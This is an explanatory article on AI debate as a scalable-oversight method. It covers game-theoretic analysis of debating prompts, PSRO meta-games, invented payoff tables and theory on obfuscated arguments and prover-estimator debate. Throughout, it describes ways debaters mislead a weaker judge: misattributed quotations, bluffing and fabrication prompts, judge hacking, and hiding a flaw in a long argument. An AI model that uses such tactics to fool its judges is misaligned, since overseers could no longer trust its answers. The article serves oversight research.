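# Equilibria among debating strategies written by language models, and what they mean for debate as oversight

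## Debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two models argue over the answer to a question, a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still reach the true answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed the idea. It belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can keep supervising AI systems as the systems become more capable than people. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the gaps that remain in the idea, and the institute has built a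 research agenda around them.

Developers train today's language models largely on feedback. A person or another model rates what the system wrote, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The result therefore depends on the rater's judgment. A rater who cannot tell a true answer from a false one that reads well will reward both, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that such training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Better raters help only until the system surpasses the best of them. Using a model as the rater does not remove the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. The judge is then by design weaker than the model being trained,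 which can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors.

### The proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, both agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, users need only the opening answers, because the threat of a debate has already shaped them.

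Two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge is ready to agree because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It has followed only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, so the judge relies on each agent to have picked the strongest line it could find. Similarly, a novice cannot evaluate a professional's move in Go, but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out. Irving and colleagues proved that, with an idealised judge and perfect play, debate settles questions far harder than the judge could check alone.

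With human judges and real models, debate depends on what its proposers called an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested this in a small experiment where the judge, an image classifier, had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, and both had to name their digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and could adapt its false claim during play, the honest debater kept an advantage but won only 74.4% of the time. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate*, a shorter account for general readers, offers the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

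### A debate about a hidden story

To test debate in ordinary language, researchers need questions that have known answers and that the judge cannot answer unaided. Several of the main experiments use *QuALITY*, a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read each text in full before writing questions about it. Other annotators then had 45 seconds to skim the text and answer a question. A question went into the "hard" subset, which holds about half of the total, if most of these annotators got it wrong but annotators with unlimited time agreed on the answer. The annotators with unlimited time also marked the most tempting wrong option.

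Debate researchers typically keep two of the four options, the right answer and that tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. The debaters may quote from it, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text word for word. This prevents debaters from passing off invented quotations as verified, though a genuine quotation can still mislead. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories, which give a judge little basis for guessing. In 91% of their debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. On average, the debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of the story per round.

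This set-up is a weak test of oversight because the judge could close the gap in information by reading the story, while the worry about advanced AI is mostly about a gap in ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called the handicap artificial and added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which judge and debaters see the same material.

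Still, the hidden story makes it easy to see how an argument misleads. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator are visitors to Earth from other worlds. Paul says he is doing research for a meat trust whose customers enjoy humanoid flesh, and the narrator says he scouts for tourists who like to watch wars. Paul frowns and remarks that this could spoil a lot of good meat. The true answer is therefore that Paul is looking for a source of protein. The false answer is that he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists, which is the narrator's job.

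The debater with the true answer quoted the line about the meat trust. The opponent quoted the line about tourists and said that Paul speaks it. Both quotations were genuine, and neither contained a speaker's name. The truthful debater correctly objected that the narrator speaks the tourist line, but supported this by repeating the same quotation in all three rounds. The opponent denied the error. A human judge chose the false answer with 55% confidence, partly because the software had verified the entire misattributed quotation.

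The truthful debater could have made a better argument from the sentence about spoiled meat, which is attributed to Paul and makes sense only from someone in the meat business. According to Khan and colleagues, the most common reason for wrong verdicts in debate was that the debater with the true answer chose quotations poorly. In another of their transcripts, the debater with the false answer tried a similar trick. The question was whether a boy named Eddie teaches his friend Teena about isotopes on a hike. One debater quoted Eddie's real explanation of isotopes as if he had given it on the hike. The other quoted Teena's mother asking for that explanation at dinner, after the hike. The judge chose the true answer with 85% confidence. Misplacing a genuine quotation won the first debate but failed in this one because the truthful debater gave a better reply.

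### Who picks the side, and what to count

Both transcripts come from assigned-side debate, in which the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues originally proposed chosen-side debate, in which the agents pick their own answers and may agree, so no one is forced to lie. For experiments, however, they recommended assigning one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested a version between the two, in which one debater defends the answer that the model itself would give and the other automatically gets the opposite. In their 2026 experiment, nobody assigns an answer. One player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution.

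The meaning of "truthful arguing wins" depends on the debate format. In assigned-side debate, a debater assigned the false answer cannot argue for it truthfully, so the test is whether the debater with the true answer wins. In chosen-side debate, the test is whether a debater who cares only about winning would choose the true answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, with the consultant defending the wrong answer half the time. Their debaters and consultants were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, and judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates against 74% of consultancies. The comparison is closer to everyday life than it may look. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, *Human-LLM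 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)

 describes a person who is deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer as being in exactly this position. It is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024, because real systems do not argue for the wrong answer half the time.

These experiments produce two scores. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend, so experimenters have the debaters swap sides and average the results. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer, and Khan and colleagues measured it by having a model debate a copy of itself. In such a match, the average win rate is always 50%, but judge accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Measuring win rate doesn't require an answer key, so developers can train on it even when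 nobody knows the true answer. But a supervisor wants judge accuracy, so debate is useful as oversight to the extent that raising win rate also raises judge accuracy.

### Debate as a game

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan of play. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines a debater's strategy as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next message, based on the question and the messages the debater has sent or received. A language model with a fixed instruction is such a rule, so a debating prompt, which tells the model how to argue, can count as one strategy, and a prompt with different advice as another. For example, the prompt used in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tells debaters to defend their own answer, attack the other one and bring up material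 that the judge has not seen.

The payoff is what a player receives at the end of the game, which here is the chance of winning. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight separate votes per debate, so a player with six votes received 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. The two payoffs always add up to one, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, which makes debate a constant-sum game.

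Suppose that debaters on stories like the one about Paul have only three prompts. "Plain" tells them to quote the relevant line and say truthfully who spoke it. "Bluff" tells them to quote any line that suits their answer and attribute it to whoever is convenient. "Check" tells them to spend most of their words tracing the opponent's quotations. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that Bluff beats Plain in 60% of debates, Check beats Bluff in 70%, and Plain beats Check in 60%, because a debater using Check makes little case for its own answer. Each prompt wins half the time against itself.

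A best response is the strategy that does best against what the opponent is currently doing. Here, Bluff is the best response to Plain, Check to Bluff, and Plain to Check, so an opponent can exploit a debater who always uses the same prompt. A debater can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which picks a prompt at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a debater uses Plain half the time and Bluff and Check a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always bluffs then wins 60% of the debates against Plain, 50% of those against Bluff and 30% of those against Check, which averages to 50%. Plain and Check also average 50% against this mixture. If both debaters use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching alone.

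Exploitability, also called NashConv, measures how far a pair of strategies is from that condition. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, so it is zero at the equilibrium. If both debaters always use Plain, each could go from 50% to 60% by bluffing, so exploitability is 20 percentage points.

A quarter of the arguments in this equilibrium are bluffs, and further training towards equilibrium would not remove them. If Bluff won only 45% of its debates against Plain and the other win rates stayed the same, Plain would beat both alternatives, and the only equilibrium would be for both debaters to always use Plain. Whether debaters argue truthfully at equilibrium depends on the win rates, which must be measured and which depend heavily on the judge.

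Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of debate both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Few experiments test this directly. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the right answer after each debate, so that judges could learn from mistakes and the results would come closer to an equilibrium between human players. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that prompting models to debate gives little evidence about the equilibria that training would produce.

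Debate may fail as a way to supervise AI systems because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a capable debater can learn to exploit that. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this failure *judge hacking*. A broader term is judge exploitation, which means winning through the judge's errors and biases instead of through sound argument. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael was asked whether rewarding wins would reward manipulation, and he answered that one has to rely on the other debater to point the manipulation out. That is a claim about the other debater's best response, and the debate about Paul shows how it can fail. Even a correct verdict leaves room for concern because many different strategies can win the same debate, as Holland and colleagues observe, and a debater may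 choose among them for its own purposes.

Three prompts are easy to reason about, but a language model can write thousands, including some that no researcher would have thought of. The question is whether truthful arguing remains a best response when models may argue in any way that an instruction can describe. No published study appears to have run the complete test, which would generate the prompts, solve the game between them and use questions with known true answers. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments that each cover part of it.

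## How debating prompts become a game that can be solved

A full test would have to cover every instruction that a language model could write, and nobody can list those. When a game is too large to write out, game theorists pick a few strategies, play them against each other many times, record the results and analyse the small game that comes out. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier uses of this approach in automated auctions and in competitions between trading programs. When the strategies are debating prompts, each player in the small game, called a meta-game, makes a single move by choosing a whole prompt. A language model then argues the debate as that prompt directs.

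Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, formally defined games of this kind. The language model stays fixed, each player picks a prompt, and the payoff is the average result of what the model does under the two prompts. A game may have no equilibrium in which each player uses a single prompt, but Zhu proved that at least one equilibrium exists if the list of prompts is finite and players may randomise over it.

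### Filling and solving the payoff table

A researcher starts with a debater model, a judge, a list of prompts and a set of questions, each with one true and one false answer. To compare two prompts, she runs four debates on every question, so that under each prompt the model argues for each answer twice, once speaking first and once second. Swapping the speaking order cancels any advantage from having the last word.

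She then enters the results in a payoff table. The entry U(i, j), in row i and column j, is the share of debates that prompt i wins against prompt j. One of the two always wins, so U(i, j) + U(j, i) = 1, and each prompt scores one half against itself. She has to play 45 pairs with ten prompts and 190 with twenty.

If one player mixes the prompts with weights σ and the other with weights τ, the first player's expected payoff is

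u(σ, τ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(i) τ(j) U(i, j).

In words, multiply each win rate by the chance that this pairing comes up, and add the results. Write u(i, τ) for the payoff of always using prompt i against the mix τ. The best response to τ is the prompt with the highest u(i, τ), and NashConv, the measure of exploitability, is

NashConv(σ, τ) = [maxᵢ u(i, τ) − u(σ, τ)] + [maxⱼ u(j, σ) − u(τ, σ)].

To find the equilibrium, the researcher looks for the weights that do as well as possible against whichever prompt is worst for them. That means maximizing v subject to Σᵢ σ(i) U(i, j) ≥ v for every column j. This is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly even for large tables. The method works because subtracting one half from every payoff turns debate into a two-player zero-sum game. For most other games, no fast general method is known. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, a player can pick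 any of them, because each guarantees the same result. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that such guarantees fail outside this class, so they would not carry over to a debate among three models or to one that also rewarded debaters for something besides winning.

### Letting a language model write the next prompt

An equilibrium of the table covers only the prompts in the table. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the algorithm that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, extends the list of prompts in rounds. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* divides each round into three phases. In the "complete" phase, the researcher plays the pairs still missing from the table. In the "solve" phase, she computes the equilibrium. In the "expand" phase, she looks for a best response to that equilibrium and adds it to the list.

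Lanctot and colleagues found their best responses by training a neural network through reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) replaced that training with a language model that writes new instructions. In the simplest of their four procedures, they ask the model for a batch of new prompts, play each against the current equilibrium mix and keep the best one. In the second, they keep asking until a prompt beats the current score. In the third, they show the model all earlier prompts in order of score and ask it to continue the series with higher-scoring ones. In the fourth, they ask for new categories of instruction and then for candidates within each, in case tone, for example, is the wrong thing to vary. The process stops when the search returns only prompts already on the list.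 They ran it on negotiations over fruit and meeting times, but their debate experiment used a fixed list of styles.

The search is limited by how well the language model writes strategies. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in card and hand games, not in debate. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote each strategy as a computer program. One game was a small version of poker with six cards, repeated for 100 hands. The model either wrote each program in a single attempt, revised it up to ten times after seeing how it scored, or worked inside an evolutionary search that kept many variants and mutated the better ones. After 20 rounds of PSRO, the resulting mix of programs played three outside opponents, one of them a near-perfect equilibrium player. The mix's worst average loss against any of the three was 19.6 with single attempts, 9.8 with revision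 and 4.4 with evolutionary search.

The information the model had about its opponents mattered even more. In rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, Hennes and colleagues tested the finished mixes against 43 hand-written programs. When the model wrote in single attempts from descriptions of the strategies it had to beat, the mix finished 130 throws ahead on average, and its worst loss was by 67. Without any information about opponents, the average was slightly higher, at 135, but the worst loss was by 614. The model also usually did better when it saw the five most important opponents than when it saw every opponent above a minimum weight in the equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues suspect that the equilibrium often rests on a single recent program, and that a model shown only that program writes a narrow answer to it. A model that writes debating prompts should therefore probably see the prompts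 it has to beat, including some that the current equilibrium has dropped.

### A worked example

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher starts with two prompts. The honest-evidence prompt, H, tells the debater to quote accurately and to say who spoke each line. The authority prompt, A, tells the debater to claim expertise and to say that specialists agree with its answer. H beats A in 60% of debates. H is the best response to both prompts, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to always use H. NashConv is zero at that equilibrium.

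The researcher now asks a language model for prompts that beat this equilibrium. One of them, F, tells the debater to fabricate evidence when the real evidence is weak. F wins 55% of its debates against H, so it goes on the list. To complete the table, the researcher also plays F against A. F loses 55% of those debates, perhaps because the judge trusts a confident expert who dismisses the evidence.

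| Prompt | Against H | Against A | Against F | Average | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, honest evidence | 50% | 60% | 45% | 51.7% | 25% |
| A, authority | 40% | 50% | 55% | 48.3% | 25% |
| F, fabrication | 55% | 45% | 50% | 50.0% | 50% |

The three prompts now form a cycle, in which F beats H, A beats F and H beats A. A researcher who always looked for a prompt that beats the latest one would cycle through the three forever. Solving the whole table avoids this by giving a mix of 25% H, 25% A and 50% F, against which each prompt wins exactly half its debates.

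F gets half the weight, even though its only advantage is five points over H, because the weights in a mixed equilibrium have to leave the opponent with no reason to prefer any prompt, and do not measure how good each prompt is. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on a simple guessing game, starts from the same principle, that each player's mix depends on the opponent's incentives, not the player's own. In a three-way cycle like this one, each prompt's weight is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two. H beats A by the widest margin, so F gets the largest weight. Adding one prompt with a modest edge has taken the game from no fabrication to at least one fabricator in three debates out of four.

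### Three meanings of "truth is an equilibrium"

"Truth wins in debate" can mean several things. It can mean that debaters who are free to choose their answer choose the true one. It can also mean that debaters argue honestly for whatever answer they are given, which even a debater with the false answer can do by quoting accurately, attributing its quotations properly and inventing nothing. The most important meaning for a supervisor is that the judge is accurate when both debaters play their equilibrium strategies.

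Honest debating and correct verdicts can occur without each other. Two honest debaters may leave the judge confused if the question is hard enough. Two fabricators may expose each other so thoroughly that the judge gets the answer right. Two debaters who both choose the true answer may also support it with invented quotations, which gives the user a correct answer but bad reasons for it.

Win rate cannot show whether the judge is accurate. Two debaters who use the same mix σ each win half the time, as a model does against its own copy, so u(σ, σ) = ½ however accurate the judge is. A single entry in the table does not show this either. Suppose H wins 65% of its debates against F when H has the true answer and 25% when H has the false one. Its overall win rate is then 45%, as in the table. F wins 75% of its debates when it has the true answer, so the judge is right in 70% of debates. Suppose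 instead that H wins 45% whichever answer it has. The entry in the table is the same, but the judge is right half the time.

The researcher therefore needs an answer key, and has to record accuracy for each pairing separately. Suppose she finds the following.

| Pairing | Share of debates at equilibrium | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| H against H | 6.25% | 0.85 |
| H against A | 12.5% | 0.80 |
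| H against F | 25% | 0.70 |
| A against A | 6.25% | 0.70 |
| A against F | 25% | 0.65 |
| F against F | 25% | 0.55 |

Before F was added, every debate was H against H and the judge was right 85% of the time. At the new equilibrium, the judge's weighted average accuracy is 67%. The debaters' win rate stayed at 50%, so a developer without the answer key would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

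A debater who could choose its answer would still choose the true one. The two tables together imply how often each prompt wins from each side. A debater with the true answer, using prompt i against prompt j, wins with a probability equal to the pairing's accuracy plus U(i, j) minus one half. A debater who chose the false answer against the equilibrium mix would do best by fabricating, and would win only about 39% of the time. That is worse than choosing the true answer if two debaters who agree each win half the time. The game therefore passes the chosen-side test but fails the test of honest argument, and its judge is wrong in a third of assigned-side debates. The chosen-side test is easy to pass because it only requires the true answer to be somewhat easier to defend than the false one.

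Averaging over sides ignores the possibility that debaters can tell which answer is true and can be prompted to fabricate only when their answer is weak. A researcher with an answer key can allow for this by building a different table, in which the rows are prompts for the debater with the true answer and the columns are prompts for its opponent. That debater's win rate is the judge's accuracy, so solving this table gives accuracy at equilibrium. In the example, accuracy is 70%, slightly higher than in the averaged game. The debater with the true answer appeals to authority instead of using honest evidence, although one would most expect honest evidence from that side, and its opponent can do no better than fabricate. Unlike win rate alone, this second table measures the judge's accuracy, but only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

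### Why a ranking gives a different answer

The prompt with the highest average score can still lose to another prompt. In the example, H has the highest average, 51.7%, but a debater who always used H would lose to anyone willing to fabricate. Ranking prompts by average score would be simpler, but it would mislead a reader into concluding that honesty is the best strategy.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, have the same weakness. They give each player a single number R and predict that player i beats player j with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400)). Fitted to the example, they would rank H first and predict that it beats F in about 52% of debates, but it wins only 45%. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed that Elo is essentially an average and cannot represent a cycle. They found a real cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with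 a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy-network version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60%. Elo rated the policy-network version highest, but that version gets 12.5% of the weight in the equilibrium of the same table, the least of the three.

Rankings can also keep a dangerous prompt off the list. In Lv, Zhang and colleagues' *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model writes programs for competitive games, much as in the work of Hennes and colleagues. But a new program enters the main pool only if it wins 60% of its games against the programs already there, and is then ranked by Elo score. This may be a sensible way to produce strong players, but it would have failed as a test of honest debate in the example. F wins 55% against H and 45% against A, an average of 50%, so it would never have entered the pool, and the researcher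 would have kept believing that honest evidence was unbeaten. PSRO admits F because it compares each candidate with the current equilibrium, which at that point consists of H alone.

Averages also depend on how many versions of each idea are on the list, and a language model asked for a hundred prompts may well write the same idea many times. If the list contains ten paraphrases of A that all perform alike, H's average rises to 58% and F's falls to 46%, the lowest of all. With ten paraphrases of H instead, F comes first with 54%, although nothing about the debates has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out that anyone can inflate a player's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent that the player beats. They proposed Nash averaging, which scores every strategy by its expected payoff against the most evenly spread equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that copies do not affect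 Nash averages. In the example, the ten versions of A would share A's 25% of the equilibrium, and F would keep its half.

Duplicate prompts can still affect the result when a game has many equilibria and the solver has to pick one, a problem Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) examined in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A common rule is to pick the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly across the listed prompts, so adding copies of a prompt can change which equilibrium is picked. If H and F were evenly matched and were the only prompts, every mixture of the two would be an equilibrium. With one version of H and nine of F on the list, the most even spread would put 90% of the weight on fabrication, and someone might report that figure as a finding about debate. Liu and colleagues devised a measure of evenness that treats similar strategies as one. A researcher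 could also report the lowest and highest share of misleading prompts across all equilibria.

In practice, ten paraphrases of the same prompt will never score exactly alike. One will score highest by luck, and the solver may give it all the weight that belongs to the group. The weight of an individual prompt therefore means little, and it is better to add up the weights of all prompts that produce the same kind of argument.

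### How many debates it takes

Each entry in the table is an estimate. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error after n debates is about 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 100 debates and 2.5 for 400. A five-point edge like F's is therefore two standard errors from zero after about 400 debates. But if the true edge is five points, 400 debates will show an edge of two standard errors or more only about half the time, and raising this to 80% takes roughly 800. At 400 debates per pair, a table of twenty prompts needs 76,000 debates, and adding one more prompt needs another 8,000. The real requirement is higher, because four debates on the same question are all affected by that question's quirks and so provide less evidence than four independent debates.

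Picking the best of many candidates makes errors worse. Suppose a language model writes 100 prompts, all exactly as good as the current mix. After 400 debates each, the luckiest will on average have won about 56%, a larger apparent advantage than F's real one over H. The researcher should therefore test the winner again on new questions before adding it.

Errors in the table also carry over into the computed equilibrium, and a chance error of just over five points in one entry can change it abruptly. If the error pushes F's win rate against H below 50%, H beats both other prompts and the computed equilibrium is entirely honest. If it instead pushes F's win rate against A above 50%, F beats both and the computed equilibrium is all fabrication.

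Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, dealt with this problem in a meta-game about negotiation, where players divided a set of items that each valued differently. Nine language model variants took part, along with simple fixed strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning, and each counted as one strategy. Smithline and colleagues estimated the payoffs, computed the equilibria and used bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty of the results.

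To bootstrap the equilibrium, the researcher would draw a new sample of the same size from her own debates, with repetition allowed, so that some debates appear more than once and others not at all. She would then refill the table from this sample and solve it again. Repeating this a thousand times would show how much the equilibrium varies. Drawing whole questions is safer than drawing single debates, because the results of debates on the same question tend to be correlated. In the invented example, with 100 independent debates per pair, nearly three in ten of the resampled tables would have an equilibrium that is either all honest or all fabrication. With 400 debates per pair, fewer than one in twenty would. A single equilibrium reported without such a check may be the result of sampling noise.

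### What a successful or failed search can show

Before the researcher asked for new prompts, NashConv for two honest debaters was zero. Once F was on the list, each of them could gain five points by fabricating, so NashConv for the same pair was 10 points. NashConv computed from a table is a lower bound on how much the debaters could really gain by switching prompts, because a better response may exist that nobody has tried.

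According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), finding an exact best response is intractable in other large games too, and poker researchers have used a limited search that gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is. With exact best responses, PSRO does reach an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case it has to go through every strategy, which nobody can do with prompts. When the loop stops, it may have found an equilibrium, or the model writing the prompts may have failed to find a better one.

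One misleading prompt that reliably beats an honest one on new questions therefore proves that the honest one is not an equilibrium strategy for that model and judge. Failing to find such a prompt, even after a thousand attempts, is much weaker evidence that the honest one is an equilibrium strategy, and how weak depends on the search method. In the poker results of Hennes and colleagues, for example, the mix that came from single attempts lost more than four times as much to its worst outside opponent as the mix from evolutionary search. Simple strategies can also reveal weaknesses. In the bargaining games of Smithline and colleagues, a rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models, so a search for ways to beat honest debaters should include some crude tactics as well as clever ones.

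Zhu proved that, against a fixed opponent, the best prompt can never do better than the best unrestricted behaviour, and may do worse, because prompts cannot produce every behaviour. A model trained to win debates could discover a way of misleading the judge that no prompt would have produced. This possibility weakens any reassuring result from a search over prompts, but not a discouraging one, since a trained model could learn to do whatever the prompted model did.

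A discouraging result could also change if another judge saw through the fabrication or debaters found a better honest strategy. Suppose a prompt, C, tells the debater to give honest evidence and trace every quotation its opponent uses. If C wins half its debates against H and 60% against each of A and F, every equilibrium again consists only of honest prompts. F still beats H, but it would lose to the honest debaters that people would then use. The researcher should therefore put as much effort into finding honest replies as into finding new deceptions, or the equilibrium will mostly reflect which of the two she asked for more often.

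She also has to read the debates, because she can't tell from the names of the prompts whether the arguments at equilibrium are honest. A debater may misquote when asked for honest evidence, or decline when asked to fabricate it. When Gemp and colleagues had a model guess from the finished text which style a debater had been told to use, it often guessed wrong. The payoff table is still valid, because it records each prompt's payoff whether or not the debater follows the prompt.

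## What the theory says about when truth wins

A search over prompts tests only some of the possible debating strategies. Mathematical results about debate cover every strategy, but only under assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the questions. Much of the theoretical work since 2018 has gone into replacing assumptions that no real debater could meet.

### What perfect debaters could settle

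Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that makes no mistakes and runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only the fairly easy questions in the class P. If a debater can give it a solution to check, it can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. If a second debater can object, the first wins only with a statement that survives every possible objection, and the program can settle still harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

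The proof uses the known fact that every question in PSPACE has the form "is there a statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement such that ...", ending in something the judge can check. Alice chooses the statements and Bob chooses the replies. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning choice at every turn, whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob has one, whatever Alice does.

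Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, so she says that 15 are at most 50 and 11 are larger. Bob says the 11 is wrong. Alice splits that count too, and Bob keeps picking the half with the error until, after seven halvings, she is left claiming that 87 is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and then divide 87 by 3. The same debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 bits takes 1,000 halvings, although nobody could ever list those numbers.

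But Bob must know which half contains the error, so he has to count the primes himself. For 1,000-bit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^500 steps, which no computer could perform. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. UK AISI notes that, under the same assumption, debate with cross-examination can solve even harder problems, whose proofs may be exponentially long. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE.

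### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When computing power is limited, a liar can win by making the error too hard to find. Beth Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It came out of experiments with people at OpenAI. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, had described a search there for ways a non-expert evaluator could get correct answers from experts.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the problem with an example from Barnes. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know that she is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that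 she is wrong about at least one interval, but to find out which he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. He guesses, Alice divides his interval into ten more, and after enough rounds they almost certainly arrive at a number that is not a factor. The judge checks that number, finds that Alice is right about it, and declares her the winner.

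Bob could object that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, so a judge who accepted this objection would have to reject every long argument. Here Bob could refute the conclusion by showing the judge the Miller–Rabin test. It is more worrying when a debater knows from long experience of similar cases that a conclusion is false but has no short way to demonstrate it.

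*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a related habit of human Go players, who deliberately complicate a game when they are losing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training could well drift towards obfuscation in some settings, since it appeared unprompted in the human experiments.

### Writing the whole argument out

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by dropping the recursion. Alice has to write out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then check each step and point to a wrong one, and the judge needs to look only at that step. An honest debater with realistic computing power can always win. In the example, Alice could no longer rely on intervals, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. An honest debater could write out the Miller–Rabin test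 in full.

The drawback is that many useful arguments are too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare writing one out to a programmer documenting how and why every piece of a large program works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary recursive debate, the programmer and a reviewer could go straight to the one function in dispute.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

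Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. A human judges the final claim, which is small enough to check.

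In each round, Alice's reward is proportional to

a × (z − p),

where p is the probability that Bob gave the claim under discussion. Alice sets a to +1 if she considers p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, z is the human's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds the computer draws answers to the new subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities, and z is 1 if those answers make the claim true. Alice thus profits when Bob contradicts himself or the human, provided that she can tell in which direction. Bob loses whatever she gains. She also receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

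Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says this, which amounts to giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% is only ten points off and she gains little. If she hides the flaw again one level down, his error shrinks to about one point. Bob now wins when neither debater can find the flaw.

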